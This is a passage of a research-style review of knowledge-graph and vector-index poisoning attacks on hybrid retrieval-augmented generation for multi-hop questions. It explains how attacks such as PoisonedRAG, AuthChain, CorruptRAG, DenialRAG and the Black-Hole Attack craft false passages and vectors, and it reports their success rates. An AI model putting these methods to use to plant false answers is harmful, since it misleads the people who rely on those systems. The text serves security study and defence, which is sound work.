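# Knowledge-graph poisoning and retrieval manipulation in hybrid retrieval-augmented generation for multi-hop questions

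## How a hybrid pipeline answers a multi-hop question and where an attacker can write to it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched by a search step, rather than from its training alone. A research team at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it in 2020. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe its main purpose as reducing hallucination, the plausible but false answers that models give where their training data are thin or out of date. A basic RAG system searches by meaning. It converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called vectors, and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This works well when a single passage holds the answer.

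A multi-hop question needs two or more linked facts, often from different documents. To find them, hybrid RAG adds a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Vector search finds a few starting passages, the system follows graph links from the entities in those passages, and the language model receives both kinds of evidence. (Engineers also use "hybrid" for a mixture of keyword and vector search, a different technique.) Anyone who can put false material into the passage collection or the graph may be able to change the answers. Security researchers call such material poison, and the amount an attacker may insert is the budget.

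An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose a company keeps product sheets, a supplier directory and a local guide in one document store, and an employee asks: "Which river runs through the town where the maker of the Kestrel pump is based?" A product sheet names Orrin Works as the maker of the pump. The supplier directory gives Dunmere as the home of Orrin Works. The local guide mentions that the River Ash flows through Dunmere. No document contains the whole answer, so the system has to assemble this chain:

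Kestrel pump → Orrin Works → Dunmere → River Ash

Orrin Works and Dunmere are bridge entities, the intermediate links that carry one hop of the question to the next. The attacker wants the system to follow a different chain, which shares the first step and branches off at Orrin Works:

Kestrel pump → Orrin Works → Calder Bay → River Lune

### Building the two stores

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts each document into passages, often called chunks. Mu and colleagues warn that large chunks obscure a text's central point and small ones break up its meaning. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), who introduced Microsoft GraphRAG in *From Local to Global*, add that longer chunks require fewer calls to a language model, but the model then misses more of the information early in each chunk. An embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, and a vector database stores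 the vectors.

A second process builds the graph. In Microsoft GraphRAG, a language model reads each chunk, lists the entities and the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each. From the directory entry it would produce the triple (Orrin Works, based in, Dunmere). Since many chunks mention the same company, the system also has to merge duplicates. Edge and colleagues merged names by exact string match and weighted each edge by how often its relationship recurred. Neither rule depends on who wrote the chunk, so if a new passage spells "Orrin Works" correctly, its claims attach to the same node as those from the genuine directory. Edge and colleagues also point out that extraction is a kind of summarising, so the graph can contain relationships that no sentence in the source states.

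### From the question to the answer

In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) divides the processing of a question into vector retrieval, entity linking, graph expansion and context merging, after which the language model writes its answer.

For vector retrieval, the embedding model turns the question into a vector **q**. A common measure of closeness between **q** and a passage vector **c** is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

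$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. From the whole collection of passages *D*, the retriever keeps the *k* with the highest scores:

$$S_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{c\in S}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c})$$

Some systems then rerank a longer list of candidates with a slower, more accurate model and keep the top *k*. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses these passages as seeds, the starting points for the graph search. The Kestrel product sheet would almost certainly be among them. The local guide is less likely to be included, because its passage on the River Ash mentions neither the pump nor its maker and competes with every other passage about a town on a river.

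Entity linking matches the names in the seeds to graph nodes, so the product sheet leads to the nodes for the Kestrel pump and Orrin Works. Other systems link from the question instead. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) match the whole question against stored triples by vector similarity, then have a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Linking is less certain when a program has extracted the graph from free text. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) omits the step from its simplest graph baseline because names in the question may not exactly match names in the extracted graph.

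Graph expansion then collects what lies near the linked entities. If *E* is the set of linked nodes and *d* the permitted depth, the reachable neighbourhood is

$$N_d(E)=\{v:\min_{e\in E}\operatorname{dist}(e,v)\le d\}$$

where dist counts the edges on the shortest path. Systems usually cap the number of nodes as well. Thornton's default is a depth of 2, at most 10 branches per node and at most 100 nodes in total, on top of 10 passages from vector search.

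The layout of the graph determines whether the search retrieves the whole true chain. With direct edges between entities, the River Ash is two steps from Orrin Works, and a depth of 2 is enough because the seed passage has already supplied the first fact. If edges only join passages to the names in them, the path runs from Orrin Works to the directory entry, then to Dunmere, then to the local guide. That path takes three steps, so a search with a depth of 2 stops one step short. Thornton's graph has both kinds of edge. The false chain has the same shape as the true one, so any depth that reaches the River Ash also reaches the River Lune.

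Context merging puts retrieved passages and graph entities into one prompt. Thornton's pipeline produces about 110 items per question. It writes each passage as its source text and each entity as a name, a type and its top three relations, with no record of the entity's source document. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat this merging step as a separate, neglected point of attack. Because a prompt has limited room, the order of the items and the cutoff rule can exclude true evidence that the search found.

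Finally, the language model *M* generates an answer *A* from the question *Q* and the merged context *C*. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as *A* = *M*(*Q*, *C*).

Poisoned text has to survive all of these steps to change *A*. For ordinary RAG, Mu and colleagues state that the false text must rank among the top *k* for the target question and, once in the prompt, must override the model's prior knowledge. A graph built from text adds a third condition, that the extracting model must turn the false statement into a node or an edge that the expansion can reach.

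### Three ways to build the graph

The simplest hybrid design is a passage–entity graph, whose nodes are passages and names, with an edge linking each passage to the names it mentions. *MiniRAG* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines text chunks and named entities in a single graph that small language models can use despite their weaker text comprehension. In this design, the false claim stays in the passage, and the graph only provides a route to it, which an attacker gains by mentioning Orrin Works in the passage.

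In graphs extracted from text, the claims in the text become edges. Microsoft GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG all work this way, but they give the language model different things to read. Microsoft GraphRAG groups closely connected entities into communities and has a model summarise each one, mainly to answer broad questions about a whole collection. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system handles questions about particular entities, retrieving relevant entities, relations, text chunks and community summaries together. LightRAG (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) extracts keywords from the question, matches them to entities and relations in a vector database and adds the immediate neighbours of each match. Its language model reads descriptions that a model wrote during indexing, along with excerpts from the original text.

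HippoRAG 2, by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, uses the graph to rank passages. It links near-synonyms whose vectors are similar enough, then runs Personalized PageRank, which simulates a walker that moves along the edges and jumps back to the seeds at intervals. The language model receives the most-visited passages in their original wording. A false triple therefore works by changing which passages the model reads, whereas in LightRAG the model may read the false relation itself. HippoRAG 2 also adds a node for each passage and joins that node to the phrases extracted from the passage, so its graph is partly a passage–entity graph.

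KG-RAG, the remaining design, starts from an existing graph of stored triples, such as Freebase. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025) describes retrieval from such graphs as two stages, identifying seed entities and then collecting nearby triples or paths. One method in the survey takes every path of up to two steps between the seed entities. Adding a document to the system's vector index doesn't change the graph, so an attacker who wants the stored facts to place Orrin Works in Calder Bay has to change the triples.

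### Where the attacker can write

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a consensus in the attack literature that the graph gives attackers a second attack surface. This contradicts the common intuition that a graph protects a RAG system because structure is harder to fake than prose. The paper also cautions that each study has tested its graph attack on its own system and by its own criterion of success, which matters for any conclusion based on that consensus. An attack's success also depends heavily on what the attacker can reach.

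The least privileged attacker can only contribute documents. In Thornton's version, this attacker has an ordinary account in one department of a company and can add 10 to 20 chunks of text through wiki edits, ticket updates or shared repositories. Thornton studies how such text exposes other departments' confidential records rather than how it causes false answers, but the route is the same. Normal processing adds each contributed document to both the vector index and the graph. In LightRAG, the document reaches the graph sooner because the update procedure processes it separately and merges the resulting nodes and edges into the existing graph without a rebuild. In the Kestrel example, the merge keeps the true edge to Dunmere and adds the edge to Calder Bay beside it, so both can influence the model's answer.

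An attacker who can edit existing documents, not just contribute new ones, can also remove true information. Someone with edit rights to the supplier directory, or with the stolen password of a person who has them, can replace Dunmere with Calder Bay. If the directory was the only source for the true edge, that edge disappears at the next rebuild. Such edits can be small. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites work in which altering a few words of source text changed the extracted graph enough to mislead later answers. Many wikis let the same account both contribute and edit documents.

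An attacker with write access to the graph database can bypass extraction. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, assume an insider with database permissions or a compromised database interface. Their attacker cannot change the source documents or restart indexing, and targets the summaries, hierarchical edges and precomputed scores stored alongside the facts. The researchers observe that representative systems keep summaries in plaintext Parquet files and scores in unprotected caches, with no separate integrity check. This makes the assumption more plausible, although it still requires a breach or a disloyal employee. Rebuilding the graph from clean documents would undo this damage, but a rebuild would not remove poison in the documents themselves.

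Tang and colleagues describe a narrower form of graph access. Their strongest attacker is an insider or compromised component that can alter the small graph assembled for one question but not the full graph. This attacker deletes triples that connect the central entities of different documents. In the example, it could delete the link between Orrin Works and Dunmere, which would remove the question's second hop without adding a false fact.

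Finally, some attackers can only ask questions. Thornton's attacker writes questions that mention shared entities to pull other departments' records into the context. This steals information but plants nothing false. Tang and colleagues consider an outside user who swaps words in a question for near-synonyms until the relevant seed passages drop in the ranking. Someone who does this to their own question mostly spoils their own answer. It becomes an attack on another person when the attacker controls a program between the user and the search, such as one that rewrites questions.

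### What the attacker knows

In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) classify attackers by their access to the model and their knowledge of the data. A black-box attacker can send questions and see answers, while a white-box attacker can inspect some or all of the retriever's weights, the stored vectors and the generator's parameters. Either may or may not know part of the document collection or the training data, which gives four types. The weakest is a black-box attacker who knows nothing of the documents, and the strongest is a white-box attacker who knows them well. A black-box attacker with a leaked copy of the documents falls in between, as does a white-box attacker without the data.

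Researchers, however, use the label "black-box" for different levels of access. The attacker in *KEPo* (2026) poisons the graph by injecting text and has no access to the private knowledge base, the model weights, the vectors or the internals of the index. Liang and colleagues likewise withhold the documents and the graph, so their attacker has to guess the entities and relations from the target questions alone. This is not very hard for the Kestrel question, because its wording shows that the graph probably links a maker to a town and a town to a river, though the attacker still needs to find out the name Orrin Works. Tang and colleagues also call their attacker black-box, but let it see the ranked list of passages that the system retrieved. Park and colleagues call their setting grey-box, because the attacker holds a representative set of users' questions and can query the graph.

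A graph-aware attacker can inspect the nodes and edges and choose which to attack. Tang and colleagues measured how much each increase in access helps the attacker, using Llama 3 8B as the answering model. Averaged over three multi-hop datasets and three retrievers, the answer score fell from 30.8 on the clean system to 19.8 when the attacker saw only rankings, and to 14.7 when the attacker could also use the retriever's gradients, which indicate how each word change would move the ranking. When the attacker also deleted connecting triples, the score fell to 13.9. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered questions, and access to the graph added little. The experiment tested deletions from a temporary graph, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who plants false relations in the permanent one.

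### What the attacker wants, and how to count success

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular false answer, here the River Lune. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer to a chosen set of questions is enough. An attacker seeking general degradation needs less effect on each question but wants to make the system unreliable across more of them, perhaps so that people stop using it. *Making Theft Useless* (2026), which proposes that owners adulterate their own graphs to make them useless to thieves, describes two ways false triples can serve these aims. They can create a misleading reasoning path, or they can make part of the graph look more important than it is, so that the retriever fetches the wrong context.

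The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Let *X* be the set of attacked questions. For each question, let *y* be the correct answer, *ŷ* the system's answer after the attack and *y*\* the answer that the attacker has chosen, with *y*\* ≠ *y*. Liang and colleagues give the untargeted rate as a formula and describe the targeted one in words, which amounts to:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}\neq y]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}=y^{*}]$$

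The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the system answers "River Lune" to the Kestrel question, the attack counts as a success under both rates. If it names a third river, the attack counts as a success only under the untargeted rate. The untargeted formula, taken literally, also counts a refusal to answer as a success, so the refusal rate needs to be reported separately. For the same set of answers, the targeted rate can never exceed the untargeted rate.

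The untargeted formula also includes questions that the system would have got wrong without the attack. Park and colleagues exclude these by counting a success only when the system answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Suppose a clean system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and after an attack it answers only 25 of those 60 correctly and still gets the other 40 wrong. The untargeted ASR is 75%, but 40 of those percentage points come from questions the system already got wrong. By Park and colleagues' criterion, the attack succeeds on 35 questions, which is 35% of all the questions or 58% of the 60 that the system originally answered correctly.

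## False passages in the vector index

An attacker who can only add documents to the company's store wants the system to answer the Kestrel question with the River Lune. The vector index is the natural target because every new document enters it and is ranked for the top *k* in the same way as the genuine ones. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) described what they call the first such attack, and most later attacks follow its structure.

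### What a poison passage has to do

Zou and colleagues start from an optimisation problem. Let *D* be the clean passages, Γ the poison, *X* the target questions and *y*\* the false answer that the attacker wants for a question *x*. The attacker looks for the Γ that achieves

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[M\big(x,\,S_k(x;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=y^{*}_x\big]$$

where *S*ₖ(*x*; *D* ∪ Γ) stands for the *k* passages that the retriever picks from the poisoned collection. The quantity to maximise is simply the targeted ASR. An outsider cannot maximise it directly, because they have neither the model's parameters nor the clean passages, and the selection of a top *k* gives no gradient to follow.

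Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions on each poison passage *p*. The retrieval condition requires the retriever to place *p* among the top *k* passages for the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when *p* is its only context. In practice *p* appears with other passages, so the generation condition is an approximation. It assumes that a passage that produces the false answer alone will also influence the answer when other passages are present.

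The two conditions can conflict. No text is closer to a question than the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such copies, the retriever returned them every time, but the ASR was only 3% on Natural Questions (single questions that people typed into Google) and 6% on HotpotQA (multi-hop questions over Wikipedia). They therefore build each passage from two parts, *p* = *s* ⊕ *i*, where ⊕ means joining them end to end. A language model writes *i*, about 30 words that present the false answer as fact. The attacker tests *i* by giving it to a model as the only context and discards it if the model does not give the false answer. Producing an *i* that passed took between one and three attempts on average.

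The other part, *s*, gets the passage into the top *k*. In the black-box form, the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever and uses the question itself as *s*. In the white-box form, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and changes the words of *s* to solve

$$s=\underset{s'}{\arg\max}\;\operatorname{sim}\big(f_Q(x),\,f_T(s'\oplus i)\big)$$

where *f*_Q and *f*_T are the encoders for questions and passages.

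With five poison passages per question, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, the attack reached an ASR of about 90% or more. On HotpotQA, the black-box form scored between 93% and 99% across eight language models. The white-box form was not reliably better, and with Google's PaLM 2 it scored 94% on HotpotQA, against 99% for the black-box form. Zou and colleagues suspect that its word changes damage the sense of the passage, and that having the question at the front helps to persuade the model. They use substring matching, which counts a success if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions the River Lune only to reject it. Human judges who rechecked the black-box results on Natural Questions found an ASR of 92% for GPT-4, instead of 97%.

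The retriever in these tests returned five passages, and the attacker planted five. On HotpotQA it returned essentially all of the poison, which left no room for genuine evidence. The 99% therefore describes a model that has read nothing but false passages. It is weak evidence about a hybrid pipeline such as Thornton's, where ten passages and up to a hundred graph nodes share the prompt. (The attack is also weaker against systems that extract a graph from the text.)

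Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They examined the top five passages retrieved by a clean system for 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most queries had fewer than three relevant passages. Five poison passages easily outnumber the relevant ones, but planting that many for every question takes a lot of effort and makes detection more likely. Later studies have mostly examined attacks that use a single poison passage.

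### One passage against a chain of documents

If an attacker inserts only one poisoned passage, a retriever that returns the top five passages will still return at least four others. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li et al., 2025) gives three reasons why a single passage may fail. The model is more likely to give an answer that several retrieved documents repeat, it is more likely to give one that agrees with what it learned in training, and a passage with a question pasted on the front reads unnaturally.

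Multi-hop questions seem harder to attack. Suppose the poison passage says only that Orrin Works is based in Calder Bay. It matches the Kestrel question poorly because it doesn't mention the pump or a river. Even if the retriever finds it, the model still needs another passage linking Calder Bay to the River Lune. The attacker therefore needs either a second poison passage or one that covers the whole chain.

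Chang and colleagues' attack, AuthChain, writes the whole chain into one passage. A language model first extracts the question's entities, the relations between them and the type of answer expected. It then drafts a passage that gives the false answer. A second call checks that the draft covers every entity and relation and returns it for revision if anything is missing. This took 1.3 rounds on average. The last step attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date, to counter the answering model's own knowledge. For the Kestrel question, the passage would connect the pump, its maker, a town and the River Lune in a few sentences and falsely attribute them to an official body.

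On 100 HotpotQA questions, with one poison passage and five passages retrieved, AuthChain had a targeted attack success rate (ASR) of 85% to 90% across six models, measured by substring matching. PoisonedRAG, also with one passage, scored 49% to 69%. The retriever returned the AuthChain passage for 98% of the questions. The chain alone scored 62% to 79% and the appeal to authority alone 66% to 82%, so both contribute to the full attack's success. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, two published defences that make the model weigh its sources more carefully, reduced the full attack's ASR to between 28% and 60%.

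Authority signals can lead a model to give a false answer even when it could answer correctly without documents and most of its context is accurate. Chang and colleagues isolated this effect using 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. They replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a false one and mixed the altered documents with unaltered ones. When three quarters of the documents were true, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time, rising to 46.1% when the researchers added authority signals to the false documents.

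The chain structure helps true documents as well as poisoned ones. With three quarters of its context poisoned, GPT-4o answered 79.7% of questions correctly when the true documents were in their original form and 88.2% when they were rewritten as complete chains. In an ordinary document store, however, the true evidence for a multi-hop question is rarely written as a complete chain. For example, a product sheet, a supplier directory and a local guide may each hold one link.

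Chang and colleagues' own figures do not support the idea that multi-hop questions are harder targets. Single-passage PoisonedRAG scored 44% to 67% on Natural Questions and 25% to 57% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, no higher than its range on the multi-hop set HotpotQA. AuthChain averaged 87.0% on HotpotQA, against 77.8% and 81.5% on the other two.

Retrieval is one likely reason. Multi-hop questions tend to name several specific things, and a passage about those things will rank high without special effort. Zou and colleagues tested their false text *i* without the question in front of it. On Natural Questions, the ASR fell from 97% to 69% because the retriever missed about half of the passages. On HotpotQA, it missed almost none, and the ASR was 100%. The attacker may also benefit because the true evidence is scattered, and no genuine passage about the Kestrel pump directly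 identifies the river as the Ash. An attacker who falsifies a single link still faces the difficulty, but writing out a complete false chain largely removes it, at least for the two-hop questions that make up HotpotQA.

### How the wording affects different models

Three other single-passage attacks use a different approach to the model's existing knowledge. They name the correct answer and explain it away.

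CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. The CorruptRAG-AS version fills in a fixed template, while CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect related questions. A convincing passage that falsely places Orrin Works in Calder Bay could therefore cause wrong answers to any question whose chain of linked facts includes the company.

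In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) use false passages of at most 100 words that call the correct answer a common mistake and explain why earlier sources made it. They present this open denial as a departure from earlier attacks, which in their view avoid the correct answer or treat it only indirectly. However, the CorruptRAG template also names the correct answer, so the new element is mainly the explanation. Across four models, removing the denial cut the mean attack success rate on HotpotQA from 76.8% to 64.2%, and moving it to the end of the passage cut the rate to 67.8%.

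Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of these attacks, with the same retriever and eight answering models. They kept only questions the clean system had answered correctly. They included PIA-direct, a simple baseline that works more like an instruction to the model than a piece of evidence. The table gives the targeted ASR on HotpotQA in per cent, measured by substring matching with one poison passage per question. The means are calculated from the rows above them.

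| Answering model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG | PIA-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73 | 86 | 85 | 94 | 57 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55 | 78 | 74 | 89 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 82 | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55 | 65 | 82 | 75 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 67 | 57 | 61 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 72 | 91 | 77 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 47 | 91 | 44 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 35 |
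| Mean | 56 | 68 | 77 | 72 | 72 |

No attack was the most successful in every test, and newer models are not necessarily safer. All five attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 was fairly resistant to four of them, but CorruptRAG, whose passages claim to contain newer information, succeeded 91% of the time. A defender who tested GPT-5.5 only against AuthChain or DenialRAG would badly underestimate the risk. All five attacks also had a higher mean ASR on HotpotQA than on either of the other two datasets, which is further evidence against the view that multi-hop questions are inherently resistant to attack.

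AuthChain does worse here than in its original paper, with 67% on GPT-4o against 88%. Zhurekbay and colleagues' threat model limits a poison passage to 100 words, which may explain part of the gap.

In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the passage presents the false answer as an update by acknowledging the old answer, inventing events that made it obsolete, and claiming that several authorities now agree on the new one. The language model that wrote the passage then answers the question from it alone, and revises the passage if its answer is not the false one. On HotpotQA, *ToxicRAG* reports a targeted ASR of 74% to 80% on four small models, compared with 67% to 70% for AuthChain and 55% to 63% for CorruptRAG-AK. An attack counted as successful only if a language model judged that it produced the false answer and that the clean system had not already done so.

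These figures deserve less weight than those in the table. The main HotpotQA test used an index of only 200 clean passages, to which Lu and colleagues added 100 poison passages, one for each question, so a third of the collection was poison. They ran each test once, and the different attacks may not have faced the same questions. The results also vary a good deal between runs. With LLaMA 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG scored 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later test with apparently the same settings. That 17-point gap is larger than its lead over every rival except the two weakest. Lu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim statistical significance.

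Lu and colleagues rank AuthChain above CorruptRAG-AK on HotpotQA, which agrees with Zhurekbay and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The order reverses on the GPT-5 models, and Lu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Poison aimed at the index

All of these attackers write text and let the embedding model turn it into a vector. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the vector and attach the text afterwards. Their Black-Hole Attack needs more access than a wiki account gives, because the attacker must either insert raw vectors into the database or upload a public dataset with precomputed embeddings and wait for someone to load it. However, the attacker does not need to know what users will ask.

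The attack relies on a property of spaces with many dimensions. Treat the stored vectors as independent draws from a distribution with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, and write tr Σ for the total variance over all dimensions. For any two of them,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

On average, the squared distance between two vectors is twice the squared distance from a vector to the centre. In two or three dimensions this has little effect, because a large collection will always contain some neighbour that is very near. In hundreds of dimensions the distances bunch tightly around their average, and the centre can be closer than the nearest neighbour. Li and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, this happens with high probability when the effective dimension, (tr Σ)²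 / tr(Σ²), is large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors and no single direction accounts for too much of the variance.

Genuine passages almost never have vectors near the centre, so poison placed there has no competition. But a real collection covers too many topics for poison at one central point to be retrieved for questions about all of them. Li and colleagues divided the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters and put poison at the centre of each. On HotpotQA, with poison equal to 1% of the collection, it took up 68% to 77% of the top ten results, depending on the embedding model. Between 90% and 94% of questions retrieved at least one poison item. Li and colleagues call this second figure an attack success rate, but it measures retrieval, not wrong answers.

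The effect on answers was smaller but still serious. Li and colleagues poisoned the database behind LongRAG, an existing question-answering pipeline, and measured F1, which scores the overlap in words between the system's answer and the correct one. On three multi-hop datasets, F1 fell from 51.8 to 37.0 (HotpotQA), from 44.5 to 33.3 (2WikiMQA) and from 23.2 to 7.5 (MuSiQue). The drop on MuSiQue, where the clean system already scored lowest, was about two thirds. The test shows that the attack makes answers less accurate in general, which is what an untargeted attacker wants, but it does not show that the attack can make a system give an answer the attacker chose, such as the River Lune.

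One per cent is also a large number of vectors. HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages, so the attacker would insert about 52,000 vectors, whereas Zou and colleagues used 500 passages to attack 100 known questions.

The attacker may not need to see the stored vectors. Li and colleagues also built poison from public collections of questions, using the same embedding model as the target. On HotpotQA, this poison worked better than poison built with full access to the database, taking 93% of the top ten results. It had little effect on 4 of the 14 datasets tested, where questions and documents had very similar vectors. Re-embedding the whole collection with a new model removes the planted vectors, but Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often.

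Large vector databases seldom compare a question with every stored vector. Many use HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), an index that links each vector to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers. A search starts in a sparse upper layer, moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question, and explores the bottom layer more thoroughly. The HNSW graph is not a knowledge graph, because its edges represent closeness between passages' vectors rather than facts about the world.

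Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, measured how this shortcut affects attacks. At 500,000 documents, an exact search took 70.5 milliseconds per question and HNSW took 0.7. HNSW is faster because it skips most documents, so it can miss a poison passage that is very close to the question. They tested Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack that targets all questions on a topic. Even for the questions used to write the poison, its retrieval rate was 8.6 percentage points lower under HNSW than under exact search at 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower at one million. HNSW does not reduce retrieval of the Black-Hole Attack's poison in this way. Li and colleagues found slightly more of it in the top ten with HNSW than with exact search, at 81% against 77% for one embedding model on HotpotQA.

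Chen and colleagues then designed poison documents that exploit the index. Some, called satellites, each cover a different group of likely questions on a topic. Others, called hubs, combine the themes that the satellites share. Because HNSW links documents with similar vectors, the hubs and satellites tend to become neighbours in the index, and a search that reaches one is likely to find more. The attacker doesn't access the index directly and needs to know only that the system uses HNSW.

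In a collection of two million Wikipedia documents, the search returned poisoned passages for over 72% of questions that the attacker had not seen, and the attack success rate (ASR) reached 31.29%. The attack succeeds when the system recommends the attacker's chosen product or other entity to someone asking for advice on the topic, rather than when it gives a false answer to a factual question. For multi-hop questions, the experiment is therefore evidence that poisoned passages can reach the prompt from a large HNSW database, but it provides little evidence of how the model would use them.

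### Larger collections, reworded questions and keyword search

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the question. Chen and colleagues found that the retriever returned PoisonedRAG passages for every question the attacker had used to write them. For other questions on the same topic, the rate was 90.8% in a collection of 10,000 documents and 9.6% in one of 100,000, where more genuine passages competed for the same places. A poison passage about the river near the Kestrel factory may have no effect when an employee asks how to get to Orrin Works.

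Rewording a known question is a much milder change, and it seems to give multi-hop questions little protection. AuthChain still scored 86% to 91% on HotpotQA after Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered DenialRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 89% to 78% with Mistral-7B and from 79% to 64% with GPT-5-mini. On HotpotQA, ASR went from 94% to 95% with Mistral-7B and from 75% to 72% with GPT-5-mini. This is likely because paraphrasing usually keeps names. However an employee phrases the Kestrel question, it will probably contain the word "Kestrel", and so will the poison passage.

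Prior conversation had a larger effect. AuthChain's ASR on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% when the target question came after three rounds of related discussion. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier exchanges may have supplied evidence for the correct answer.

The main experiments insert each poison passage as a finished unit, so they leave out a further obstacle, document processing. If a real system's chunking splits a PoisonedRAG passage between its two halves, one chunk matches the question without giving an answer, and the other gives the false answer but may rank too low to be retrieved. A passage of 30 to 100 words will often fit inside one chunk, but the surrounding text will then alter its vector. *Confundo*, another study of RAG poisoning, examines both document processing and rephrased questions.

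The choice of search method can also block some attacks. Keyword-vector search combines vector similarity with a score for the words that a question and a passage share. *Semantic Chameleon* tested it against poisoned text optimised for vector search and measured how often the search returned the attacker's cooperating documents together (co-retrieval). Adding the keyword score reduced the co-retrieval rate from 38% to 0%, but the rate rose to between 20% and 44% when the attacker optimised the text for both scores.

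Keyword-vector search should work best against poisoned text that is close to the question in vector space but shares few of its words, such as text made by adjusting words to follow a retriever's gradients. It should work less well against black-box PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, whose passages all begin with a copy of the question, because a keyword score would probably raise their ranking.

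## False relations in a graph built from text

Poison aimed at a graph built from text has to get through extraction as well as retrieval. Liang and colleagues tested this with the black-box form of PoisonedRAG, using five poison passages per question. On MuSiQue, the untargeted attack success rate (ASR) was 88.4% against plain RAG, 57.6% against Microsoft GraphRAG and 59.6% against LightRAG. On cyber-security questions, it was 97.4% against plain RAG, 68.4% against GraphRAG and 63.2% against LightRAG. On geographic and medical questions, it was only 10 to 13 percentage points lower against the graph systems than against plain RAG.

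Part of that gap may not come from the poison. Liang and colleagues wrote their questions by following two relations from a random entity in a graph that Microsoft GraphRAG had already built, so the graph always contained the path to the answer. Plain RAG probably got some of these questions wrong even before the attack, which would inflate its untargeted ASR. *KEPo* provides a check because it scores targeted attacks and also reports the ASR among questions that the clean system answered correctly. By that measure, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 82.5% of MuSiQue questions against plain RAG and 46.4% against a simplified version of Microsoft GraphRAG. The graph does weaken the attack, but not enough to make the system safe, since it still gives the attacker's answer almost half the time.

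### Why PoisonedRAG loses strength

Liang and colleagues explain the drop by what happens at extraction and at ranking.

PoisonedRAG attacks the answer directly, so for the Kestrel question its passages would state that the river is the Lune without mentioning the town where Orrin Works is based. The extracting model may leave such a statement out of the graph. Liang and colleagues report that when a chunk contains both a genuine and a false statement, the model tends to write the accurate description, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible. They attribute this to the model's determinism, but that explanation is unconvincing because a deterministic model can make the same error every time. The model may instead have recognised the false statements, since the geographic, medical and cyber-security sets come from Wikipedia, an open medical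 graph and a public catalogue of hacking techniques, all of which were probably in its training data. A private supplier directory would not have that protection, because the model would not have seen it in training.

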